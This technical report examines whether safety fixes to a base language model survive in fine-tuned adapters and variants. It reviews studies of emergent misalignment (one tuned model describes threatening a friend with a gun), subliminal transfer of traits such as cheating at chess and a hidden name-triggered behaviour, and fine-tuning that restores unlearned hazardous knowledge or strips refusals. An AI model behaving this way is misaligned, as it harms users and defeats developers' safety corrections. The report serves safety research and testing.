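Schreiber and Goldstein ran a larger test with better controls. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from the effect of tuning on any code. They gave each version 240 neutral openings to complete. For one about a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

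The effect appeared again in the dated GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI had offered customers for fine-tuning. Of 12 open models, three showed it in one of two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both. Those two each have more than 200 billion weights, so experiments on small models may underestimate the risk for the large ones that companies sell.

The result of two out of 12 came from one kind of data, and other data can be worse. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and tuning methods, even with LoRA adapters of rank 1, so a very small adapter can change a model's behaviour broadly.

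Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training and found that they had usually learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

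Customers of a fine-tuning service may find this hard to copy. Microsoft's service saves a checkpoint after each full pass through the data, and these experiments used only one pass, so the safe point would have passed before the first save. They can instead use smaller training steps. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's step size to 3% of the original setting, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and 97.7% of the task performance remained.

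Stopping early may hide the problem in some models instead of preventing it. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early version of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites similar results for three remedies in production use. The remedies made misaligned answers rarer, but particular contexts, including entirely harmless prompts, could still trigger some.

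Researchers also disagree about how solid the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in answer length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned, then aligned, then misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that measured rates vary considerably with the judge and the cut-off score, and that the cause is still disputed.

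The base has some influence even here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal signals in response to test questions before any narrow tuning, and from these they could predict how well aligned its answers to the same questions would be after tuning. If this holds up, a variant can inherit a weakness that causes no trouble in the base and appears only after tuning on the wrong data.

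### Checks before a variant goes live

A developer who finds a flaw in a base model should suspect that every variant has it too. But a good test result for the base doesn't show that a variant would also do well, so the owner of each variant has to test it. A bank with a lending assistant, for example, can't rely on the developer's tests of the base or on another bank's tests of a different variant.

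Commercial services run some checks on the variants themselves. Microsoft screens the training data and tests the finished model in simulated conversations, and OpenAI has its own safety check.

Screening the tuning data does little to prevent the problems described here, because most came from data with nothing visibly wrong in it. Maths problems, loan decisions and insecure code contain no violence or hate. Schreiber and Goldstein must have tuned GPT-4o through a commercial service, since OpenAI has not released its weights, and any checks in force at the time did not stop them from using the result.

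Simulated conversations are a better safeguard. They should catch a collapse like that of the Llama variant that refused only 13.6% of harmful requests. They would probably miss the lending variant, whose general scores hardly moved, and a planted behaviour that appears only under conditions the simulation never creates. A pass also doesn't show whether the variant is worse than its base. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* scores the change from the base, so that old faults don't count as new misalignment. It also compares each suspect variant with one tuned on matching harmless data, to rule out the ordinary effects of tuning.

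Owners can add checks that suit the job. SafeTune includes a release gate that lets a repaired model through only if it reaches set safety scores, and stores it as a numbered version that the owner can later roll back. The scores reflect only what the tests cover, so a lender would need to include fair-lending prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether the answers are coherent before trusting any safety score. For a variant that gives only one-letter answers, they suggest rewriting the safety questions as multiple choice, so that the test resembles the variant's normal work.

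## Replacing the base underneath an existing adapter

The fastest way to spread a fix is to change the shared base and keep every adapter as it is. Every variant whose adapter is a separate file then runs on the corrected base from the next request. Retraining 2,000 adapters instead would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, since Xu and colleagues put the training time for one adapter at about four hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) added an old adapter to an updated base in half a minute of GPU time, whereas training a new one for the same task took more than 40 hours.

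The drawback is that nobody has tested the resulting variants. The developer has tested the corrected base alone, and each variant's owner has tested the adapter on the old base.

### Why the two changes do not simply add

Suppose a model has only two weights, 2 and 3, and outputs their product, 6. The developer fixes a flaw by adding 0.5 to the first weight, which raises the output by 1.5, to 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. A customer's adapter, trained on the old model, adds 1 to the second weight, which raises the old model's output by 2, to 2 × 4 = 8. Adding both increases to the original 6 predicts an output of 9.5, but the model with both changes outputs 2.5 × 4 = 10.

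The missing 0.5 is the interaction between the two changes. If the weights are a and b, the fix is f and the adapter's change is t, then

(a + f)(b + t) = ab + fb + at + ft

The last term, ft, is 0.5 × 1. It appears only when both changes are present, so neither the developer's test nor the customer's included it.

Two changes to the same matrix do add exactly. With a base update D, a layer computes Wx + Dx + BAx. The interaction arises because each layer works on the output of the one before. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, write out the formula for a feed-forward block, a standard part of a language model that contains two matrices in a row. With a base update included, it becomes

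(W₂ + D₂ + B₂A₂) σ((W₁ + D₁ + B₁A₁)x)

where σ is a fixed function that isn't a straight line. The update to the first matrix now passes through the adapter's change to the second, and the adapter's change to the first passes through the update to the second. A model has dozens of such blocks, one after another. If both changes are small, each product of the two is smaller still, which is a reason to hope that an old adapter will keep working. But nobody can tell from the formula alone how much the products add up to.

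### How an adapter can cancel a fix

A fix can also disappear without any interaction. If the developer adds 0.5 to a weight and the adapter subtracts 0.5 from the same weight, the variant keeps the flawed value.

This could easily happen with refusals, since fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens them. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes adapters that were trained on a specialist subject without safety examples and leave the combined model without refusals. Even if the developer strengthens the base's refusals, such an adapter still contains the changes that weakened them.

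Methods for repairing tuned models rely on the same idea. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) treats a change made by tuning as possible interference if it moves a weight in the opposite direction from safety training. *CSULoRA* (2026) estimates the direction of safety training by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version, then splits an adapter into parts according to how much they overlap with that direction.

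An adapter can also correct a flaw that the developer later fixes. Suppose a base model gives delivery dates one day too early, and a retailer's examples have taught the adapter to add a day. Once the developer fixes the base, the retailer's variant gives dates one day too late.

### Old adapters on updated bases

Khan and colleagues got the most encouraging results. They trained a small adapter on Mistral-7B for each of seven tasks, trained the base further on a general set of instructions and answers, and then attached the old adapters unchanged. The old adapters were never more than 1.04 percentage points less accurate than new ones trained on the updated base. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the old adapter scored higher, at 41.32% against 34.95%.

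Khan and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker. Reusing an old adapter leaves out only the difference between it and the adapter that retraining would have produced. They measured this difference on four tasks and call it negligible because it was, on average, about 136 times smaller than the weights of the whole patched model. But an adapter's changes are usually tiny compared with the base's weights, and they still matter. On WNLI, a reading test, the updated base scored 57.72% without the adapter and 83.10% with it. A better test would compare the size of the difference with the size of the adapter's changes.

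Old adapters did much worse when Gu and colleagues moved them to an actual new release. They trained adapters on Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and put them on its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same architecture. Average accuracy on eight common-sense tests fell from 84.1% to 69.1%, while new adapters trained on Qwen2.5 reached 85.1%. Accuracy rose on two science tests but fell from 73.1% to 18.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would get about half of these right, so the variant was probably giving many answers in a form the marking program did not accept.

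The same release halved a maths adapter's accuracy on GSM8K, from 80.97% to 40.03%, but raised a programming adapter's score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 62.80% to 75.61%, slightly above that of a new adapter. Another model family, InternLM, showed the same split. One base update can therefore improve some variants in a fleet and make others much worse.

Gu and colleagues compared the two versions' internal signals to find the cause. Signals in the attention layers, which relate words to each other, were similar, but those in the feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of a model's knowledge, had changed. They therefore trained new adapters on the old base while randomly switching off parts of the feed-forward layers, so that the adapters would depend on them less. These adapters averaged 84.3% on the new base without retraining, although they scored only 63.3% on BoolQ. Owners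 have to use this method before the base changes, so it doesn't help adapters already in service.

The size of the update probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since a new release usually involves far more training than Khan and colleagues' update. A narrow fix should be closer to their update. But when Chen and colleagues copied personal adapters to a moderately updated base with the same architecture, 18 of 19 users still got less accurate results.

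### Weighting the update and the adapter

Xu and colleagues, who had found that old adapters did worse on every updated base but still better than no adapter, tried to improve the match by giving each change its own weight. If D is the base update and T is the old adapter's change, they form the sum

αD + βT

and look for the best values of α and β. In an early experiment on 20News, which involves sorting documents into 20 topics, setting both to 1 gave an accuracy of 35.6%. With α = 0.6 and β = 1.9 it was 77.2%. On MMLU, better values raised accuracy from 52.4% to 73.4%.

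Whether an α below 1 would undo part of a fix depends on which base receives the sum. If the software adds it to the old base W, the variant is W + αD + βT. Plain reuse of the adapter then means setting both values to 1, and α = 0.6 would discard 40% of the fix. If the software adds the sum to the updated base, W + D, the variant is

W + (1 + α)D + βT

Plain reuse then means α = 0 and β = 1, and α = 0.6 applies the fix about 1.6 times. (This is approximate because the method first compresses D to the size of an adapter.)

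Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about which base they use. Their scoring formula and step-by-step algorithm both use the updated base, so only a negative α would undo any of the fix. But in discussing the early experiment, they call (1, 1) the naive sum and treat an α below 1 as holding back part of the update, which fits only the old base. If the experiment followed the algorithm, 35.6% is the accuracy of a model that received the update roughly twice, so it is weak evidence about plain reuse.

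A large β is a more likely threat to a fix. The method's search produced β values between 1.4 and 1.9, which also amplify anything in the adapter that opposes the fix. Suppose the fix adds 0.5 to a weight and the adapter subtracts 0.2, so reusing the adapter unchanged keeps 0.3 of the change. With the values found for a sentiment task, α = 0.1 and β = 1.7, the remaining change would be 0.5 + (0.1 × 0.5) − (1.7 × 0.2) = 0.21. The search uses 512 examples from the variant's own task, so it would not reveal the loss of part of a safety fix.

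The weighted sum is meant as a starting point for more training. Including the search, Xu and colleagues took 5,437 minutes to update adapters for six tasks, compared with 12,628 minutes to train them from scratch. The updated adapters were also slightly more accurate on average (89.9% against 88.8%). The researchers tested only base-model updates made by further training on general data, and left updates that change a model's alignment, such as its refusals, for later work.

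### Moving fine-tuning in both directions

A fully fine-tuned variant has no separate adapter, but its owner can make something similar by subtracting the old base's weights from the variant's. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) computes this difference and adds it to another version of the base. The paper calls this *recycling* when the difference moves from an older version to a newer one, and *backporting* when it moves the other way.

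Recovery depends on recycling when a developer ships a corrected base, and on backporting when the developer restores an older base after customers have already tuned the newer one.

Lin and colleagues tested both on Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. They took the changes that turn each base into Instruct, Meta's own chat version, and added them to the other base. The table gives scores in percent.

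| Model | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | ARC-C (school science) | GPQA (advanced science) | MMLU (general knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 79.7 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + 3.1 tuning | 82.8 | 44.7 | 83.0 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 82.4 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
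| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 79.2 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 tuning | 79.8 | 29.9 | 82.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 83.8 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Tuning still worked on a different base. With the Llama 3.1 tuning, the Llama 3.0 base equalled or beat Llama 3.0 Instruct on five of the six tests. The Llama 3.0 tuning also worked on the Llama 3.1 base, but the result trailed Llama 3.1 Instruct by 20.4 points on competition maths.

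We can't tell from these scores whether an improvement to the base would reach its variants. The two untuned bases differ by no more than two points on any test, so there was hardly any improvement to pass on. The Llama 3.1 base with the older tuning scored within about 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct on every test except instruction following, so its scores depended mostly on the tuning. That is good for an owner who wants a variant to keep working, but less encouraging for a developer who wants a base fix to change the variant's behaviour.

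Customers more often tune a finished chat model, and Lin and colleagues tested that case too. They tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on three languages and applied the resulting changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multilingual exam rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because the new model was already better than the old tuned one. An owner should therefore also test the new base without the transferred changes, since the variant may no longer be needed.

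### How far apart two versions can be

Lin and colleagues then used OLMo 2 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, to find out when the method fails. They chose three checkpoints from the first stage of training, which used general web text, and two from a shorter second stage on better and more technical material. They tuned all five on the same maths examples and added each set of changes to each of the other four checkpoints.

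The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning and 75.5% with its own fine-tuning. Applying the fine-tuning changes from the other second-stage checkpoint to the untuned final checkpoint raised its score to 77.1%, and applying those from the end of the first stage raised it to 70.3%. But changes from the two earliest checkpoints lowered it to 19.6% and 17.3%. Backporting changes from the final checkpoint to the earliest one also failed. The earliest checkpoint scored 13.2% untuned and 45.1% with its own fine-tuning, but only 11.9% with the final checkpoint's changes.

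Taking changes from a nearby checkpoint was not enough for the weaker checkpoints. The earliest reached only 19.0% with changes from its nearest neighbour, far below its score when tuned directly. Lin and colleagues conclude that a base has to be fairly capable before borrowed tuning helps it much.

They explain the effect of distance by *linear connectivity*. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are the full sets of weights of two models, and someone mixes them in the proportion

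(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The models are linearly connected if every such mixture performs about as well as the originals. If the mixtures in the middle perform much worse, a barrier separates the models.

A model's error is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a set of weights. Linearly connected models lie in the same valley, so a weight change that lowers one model's error will probably lower the other's. If a ridge separates the models, the same change may lower one model's error and raise the other's.

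Lin and colleagues inferred connectivity from which transfers worked and did not measure the error of the mixtures, so connectivity remains a plausible hypothesis. Before replacing a base, an operator could check for it with little compute by testing a few mixtures of the old and new weights, which requires no training. A barrier, where the mixtures have higher error than the old and new weights, would be a warning, but finding none would not prove that a particular adapter still works.

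A failed transfer can still save time if the owner has kept the training data. Lin and colleagues tuned the final OLMo checkpoint again, starting from the combination that had scored 17.3%. It reached 78.7%, three points higher than with ordinary tuning.

### Adapters for a different architecture

An old adapter won't load if the new base has different layers or matrix sizes. Even when the two models have the same shape, their internal units may not correspond if they were trained separately. One model might use its fifth unit to recognise dates while the other uses its ninth, so an adapter that changes the fifth would alter the wrong unit in the second model. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes one remedy, called rebasin, which maps one model's weights into the same low-loss region as the other's.

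In *LoRA-X*, Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025) designed an adapter that is easier to move to a new base. They split each weight matrix in the base model into directions, each with a strength. Their adapter can change only the strengths of the strongest directions, while an ordinary LoRA adapter can add new directions. To move the adapter, they found the matching directions in the new base and applied the changes there.

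LoRA-X worked well for adapters that teach image generators a visual style. On one measure of image quality, an adapter moved to a smaller relative of its base scored 0.307, against 0.296 for one trained there directly. An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 32 lost about a fifth of its score in the same move, so LoRA-X is little help with ordinary adapters already in use. Farhadzadeh and colleagues also worked mainly with image models from the same family, and describe transfer between families as an open challenge.

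*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to ordinary adapters and moved them between small Llama, Qwen and Gemma language models. The software finds the strongest directions in both bases, calculates a transformation that aligns them and applies it to the adapter. This took about six minutes on one GPU and needed no training data.

The results are hard to interpret because the adapters did little even on the models they were trained for. Xia and colleagues report an average gain over the base of 0.85% for moved adapters and 0.98% for directly trained ones, although the 16 results in their table average about 0.7% and 1.3%. Four of the moved adapters changed nothing. Direct training helped Llama most on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely ending to a passage. It raised accuracy from 56.57% to 60.92%, while the moved adapter reached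 only 56.67%. On a science test, the moved adapter came much closer to direct training, scoring 70.65% against 70.82%. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that differences in architecture reduce the quality of the match, and they tested no model with more than 3 billion weights.

Chen and colleagues also got poor results when they tried one published mapping on an upgrade of Microsoft's Phi model. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind fall well short of direct fine-tuning and introduces one that does better.

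Some of the newest work copies the effect of tuning instead of translating the changed weights. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) matches how tuning alters a model's internal signals, so that the effect can be transferred between models of different widths. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026) extends the approach to models with different numbers of layers. But copying a variant's behaviour more faithfully could also copy the flaw that the new base was meant to remove, if the flaw affects the signals that tuning changed.

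### Whether a safety fix survives

All these studies measure how well a variant does its job after the base changes. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that repairs a safety flaw in a base, puts old adapters on the repaired version and checks whether the flaw returns. High task accuracy would not show whether it had, because a variant can sort news or solve maths problems well and still leak confidential instructions.

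The closest evidence concerns guardrail probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals to detect harmful requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) kept probes unchanged while updating the model beneath them. With the same amount of training, updating on safety data worsened the probes' performance more than updating on general instructions. The suggested reason is that safety training makes the signals for harmless requests more similar to those for harmful ones. Adapters differ from probes but also depend on the old base's internal signals, so a safety fix may disturb old adapters more than Khan and colleagues' general updates did.

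A direct test would have to measure the flaw in the old base, the fixed base, the old variant, and the old adapter on the fixed base. Suppose the old base leaks private data in 40% of trials, the fixed base in 10%, and the old variant in 50%. If the effects of the fix and the adapter simply added, the variant would leak in 20% of trials on the fixed base. If the real figure were 35%, the fix would have removed 30 percentage points of leakage from the base but only 15 from the variant. The developer could measure the two bases once for all the variants, but someone would have to take the other two measurements for every adapter.

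## Rebuilding variants on a corrected base

The most thorough way to carry a fix to a variant is to train the variant again on the corrected base. The new adapter learns with the fix already in place, so the result doesn't depend on two separately trained changes working together. But a developer can rarely retrain a whole fleet of variants alone, because other people hold much of what retraining requires.

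### What retraining takes

| Requirement | Who usually has it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The customer, or a user's phone | Someone has deleted them, or they are too confidential to share |
| Recipe (method, settings, seed, order of jobs) | The provider's job records, or the customer who wrote the training program | The records leave out a setting |
| Tests | The customer | The person who judged the old variant has left |
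| Computing time | The provider | Every customer needs it in the same week |
| Consent to use the data again | The customer, and sometimes the people the data describes | The original permission covered a single training job |

Hosted services often lack the examples. In *Trans-LoRA*, Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe a cloud provider that stores thousands of customers' adapters but may not be allowed to store the data used to train them. They consider it impractical to ask every customer to resend the data or do the retraining.

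Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters would take 8,000 GPU-hours. With a hundred GPUs, that would take 80 hours after every base update and cost $16,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Starting from the old adapters, as their method does, would take less time. The estimate leaves out failed runs and testing. Staff time may well be scarcer than computing time, since spending just one hour checking each new variant would add up to about a year of full-time work.

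Chains of variants take longer because the owner has to rebuild them in order. For example, the insurer with style, claims and national variants can't start rebuilding the national ones until the other two are ready.

Every rebuilt variant needs testing because retraining doesn't reproduce the old one. Chen and colleagues ran some retraining jobs twice with identical settings, and the two results differed in accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. Retraining can also cause *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, which an owner who looks only at average accuracy would miss. In one of their upgrades, retrained variants were 2.4 points more accurate on average than the old ones but failed on 21% of the cases the old ones got right.

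### Using the old variant as a teacher

Even if the training examples are gone, the old variant still holds much of what it learned from them. Its owner can give it new questions, record its answers and train an adapter for the corrected base on those answers. This is distillation, with the old variant as teacher and the new one as student. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues believe they were the first to use it to move adapters between bases with almost none of the original data.

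Finding good questions is the difficult part, so the method prepares for it while the customer's data is still available. Alongside the customer's adapter, the provider trains a *discriminator*, a second adapter that distinguishes the customer's real questions from artificial ones. The provider also keeps five sample questions and answers, from which the customer can remove anything confidential.

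When the base changes, the new base generates questions that resemble the five samples. The discriminator discards any it classifies as artificial, and the process repeats until there are as many questions as in the original data. The old variant answers them, and the provider trains the new adapter on the answers.

Wang, Ghosh and colleagues tested this on 27 reasoning tasks, moving adapters from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to one with 13 billion. The rebuilt variants averaged 43.4% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for the old variants and 37.9% for the new base without adapters. Accuracy fell to 42.0% without the discriminator and to 37.3% when random Wikipedia text replaced the artificial questions. A second move, to a Gemma model, did not reduce accuracy either. Each task took about 10 hours on one V100, an older GPU than the A100.

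The method sometimes failed because the new base misunderstood the task. For one test about ambiguous pronouns, it wrote multiple-choice questions with no right answer. Using 15 samples instead of five improved the results by 13%. The main comparisons also leave out retraining on the original data, so they don't show how much accuracy an owner loses without that data.

Training the discriminator requires the variant's data, so the full method doesn't help with variants whose data is already gone. The discriminator may not be essential, though. When Chen and colleagues adapted it to their own system, it changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

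### Heirloom and personal adapters

A phone may keep only part of each training example. For instance, an app that suggests film tags has more reason to keep the film descriptions than a record of the tags its user chose. Chen and colleagues built Heirloom to rebuild a personal adapter from the descriptions alone, without sending anything about the user off the phone.

Heirloom first has the phone run the old base with the user's adapter and record the probability this model gives to each of 15 tags for every stored film. The records for 128 films take up about 3.8 kilobytes. The phone then unloads the old base, loads the new one and trains a new adapter to reproduce the recorded probabilities. Training starts from the vendor's adapter, a general film-tagging adapter that the supplier of the base trained on public data.

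Loading one base at a time saves memory. While training an adapter for a model with 4 billion weights, the test phone had 2.2 gigabytes free, too little to also load the old base, which would have taken 3.9 gigabytes.

The training reduces a measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the old model's probability for a tag and q is the new model's, it is the sum over all tags of

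p × log(p/q)

Suppose the old model gives a film a 60% chance of the tag "dark comedy" and a 40% chance of "violence". A new model that gives them 90% and 10% picks the same tag, but its divergence from the old model is about 0.31, while an exact match would score zero. The new adapter therefore learns how strongly the user favours each tag, as well as which tag comes first. When Chen and colleagues used only the top tag, accuracy was 1.8 to 3.3 points lower.

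Comparing tags also works when the two bases have different vocabularies. Qwen3's vocabulary has about 152,000 units of text and Qwen3.5's has about 248,000, so their probabilities for the next unit can't be matched one to one.

The main test used the public histories of 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. Chen and colleagues trained on three quarters of each person's films and tested on the rest, rotating which quarter was used for testing. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the share of negative flips in brackets.

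| Model | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New base with the vendor's adapter | 38.9 (47) | 46.7 (38) | 43.3 (38) |
| Retraining with the user's tags | 56.7 (21) | 61.2 (15) | 57.2 (17) |
| Heirloom with the user's film descriptions | 56.2 (14) | 59.5 (15) | 56.7 (13) |
| Heirloom with public film descriptions | 53.8 (14) | 58.0 (13) | 55.1 (13) |

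Users who started over with the vendor's adapter lost 15.4 points of accuracy on the first upgrade and 12.1 on the second. Heirloom recovered all of that accuracy without the user's tags. The improvement came from the user's own preferences, since accuracy stayed 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model when the teacher was the old base with the vendor's adapter.

Heirloom also did better than copying the old adapter where copying was possible. On the update where copying had lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and lost 23% of the old model's right answers, Heirloom lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and lost 13% of those answers.

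Real labels helped more in other tasks. For writing headlines in a user's style, retraining on the user's own headlines beat Heirloom for nine of ten users on both upgrades tested. For predicting product ratings, each of 100 users had 450 reviews for training. Heirloom was 0.9 points below the old model with 128 reviews per user and 0.7 points above it with all 450. Phones that delete old inputs to protect privacy will therefore get somewhat worse rebuilds.

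On a OnePlus 15 phone, the 4-billion-weight upgrade took 38 minutes and 20% of the battery, which is reasonable for an overnight job. Retraining with labels used only 5.3% of the battery because it needed fewer passes through the data. When the phone had no stored descriptions, learning from public ones took about two hours and 60% of the battery. A fan cooled the phones during the timed runs, so a phone without one may take longer.

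Heirloom needs the old base to stay available until it has answered every question. An operator who found a serious flaw in that base would want to withdraw it immediately. The operator could block users from the old base and still run it privately as a teacher, but should not delete the weights yet.

### Flaws that pass from teacher to student

A student model copies its teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. Chen and colleagues found that retraining on the user's real tags corrected more of the old model's errors than Heirloom did. A few wrong film tags hardly matter, but if the old base had a safety flaw, the teacher probably has it too, and the student could copy it.

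When the flaw is visible in the teacher's answers, the owner can remove those answers before training. But models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences contained no reference to the animal, but students trained on them sometimes picked up the obsession. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

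Passing a trait from one model to another seemed to depend on a shared base. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that Cloud and colleagues could pass a preference for owls between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared base would help. Suppose the student's weights differ from the teacher's by a small change t. For an input x, let g(x) list how strongly the output responds to each weight. The two outputs then differ by about g(x)·t, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If a small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by s, then

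s·t = η Σ (g(x)·t)²

where η is a positive number that sets the step size and Σ adds up the results for all inputs. A sum of squares is never negative, so the step can't take the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the models have different bases, their outputs respond to their weights in different ways and this guarantee disappears.

On a corrected base, the student starts from W + D, where D is the fix, and the teacher is W + T, where T is the change made by the old adapter. The difference between them is T − D, so the formula implies that imitating the teacher may teach the student the customer's task but also partly remove the fix. This argument is exact only for very small changes, and nobody seems to have tested it on a corrected base. It also suggests that the risk is greatest after a narrow fix, when the old and new bases are most alike.

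Later experiments show that the teacher and student don't strictly need a shared base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number sequences and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in a comparison group. When the teacher and student were both built on the same small model, Pythia-160M, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two bases had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

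A shared base did not consistently help traits transfer when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears this way in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Heirloom also trains on probabilities, but only for a short list of tags, which may make unrelated traits less likely to transfer.

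Traits more serious than a love of bears can spread this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student with the same base, trained only on the teacher's number sequences, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it.

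Subliminal learning does not always happen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama 3 students hardly changed. In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher one strong trait, so the results don't measure how often an ordinary flaw would spread. Still, an owner who has the original examples should prefer them to a flawed teacher's answers. An owner who has to use the teacher should test the new variant for the flaw, because removing suspicious answers may not be enough.

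### Fixes that later training undoes

Even a variant rebuilt from the original examples can lose the fix, because the customer's training changes the corrected weights. A developer can measure this before releasing a repaired base. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes a suitable test, which trains a new adapter on 2,000 ordinary examples while keeping the fix frozen underneath. It then calculates

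relapse = (fixed model after tuning − fixed model before tuning) / (original model − fixed model before tuning)

Suppose the original model leaks private data in 40% of trials and the fixed model in 10%. If tuning the fixed model raises its rate to 25%, the relapse is 15/30, so tuning has undone half of the fix. A more careful test is to tune the original model in the same way and subtract the change in its leak rate from the 15-point rise, in case the tuning would have increased leaks anyway.

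Some of the best evidence comes from *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a common unlearning method called RMU to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open model. After RMU, the model got 68% of questions about that knowledge wrong, up from 36%. They then tuned the model on six harmless tasks, such as maths problems and sorting news, and the share it got wrong averaged 42% over the course of tuning. By the formula above, that is a relapse of about 81%.

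Fine-tuning can bring removed text back almost completely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used another method, NPO, to make a model forget BBC news articles, which cut its score for reciting them from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning the model on common-sense puzzles then raised the score to 57.3.

Fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the tuning data doesn't resemble the removed material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned a Harry Potter passage recovered it after training on descriptions of the characters. In another case, training on less closely related subjects, such as chemistry, brought back unlearned knowledge of business. One possible explanation, from *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that unlearning makes the model less likely to express the knowledge but leaves it in the weights. Using a small adapter may not prevent recovery.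 *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found the same pattern with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64 as with full fine-tuning.

Extra safety training is also fragile. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither version gave any harmful answers on the test. They then fine-tuned both versions, and the model as Meta had released it, on harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

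| Starting model | Before tuning | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples | Full tuning, 100 examples | Full tuning, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| 256 safety examples added | 0.0 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 85.7 | 74.8 |
| About 10,000 safety examples added | 0.0 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 59.6 | 67.6 |

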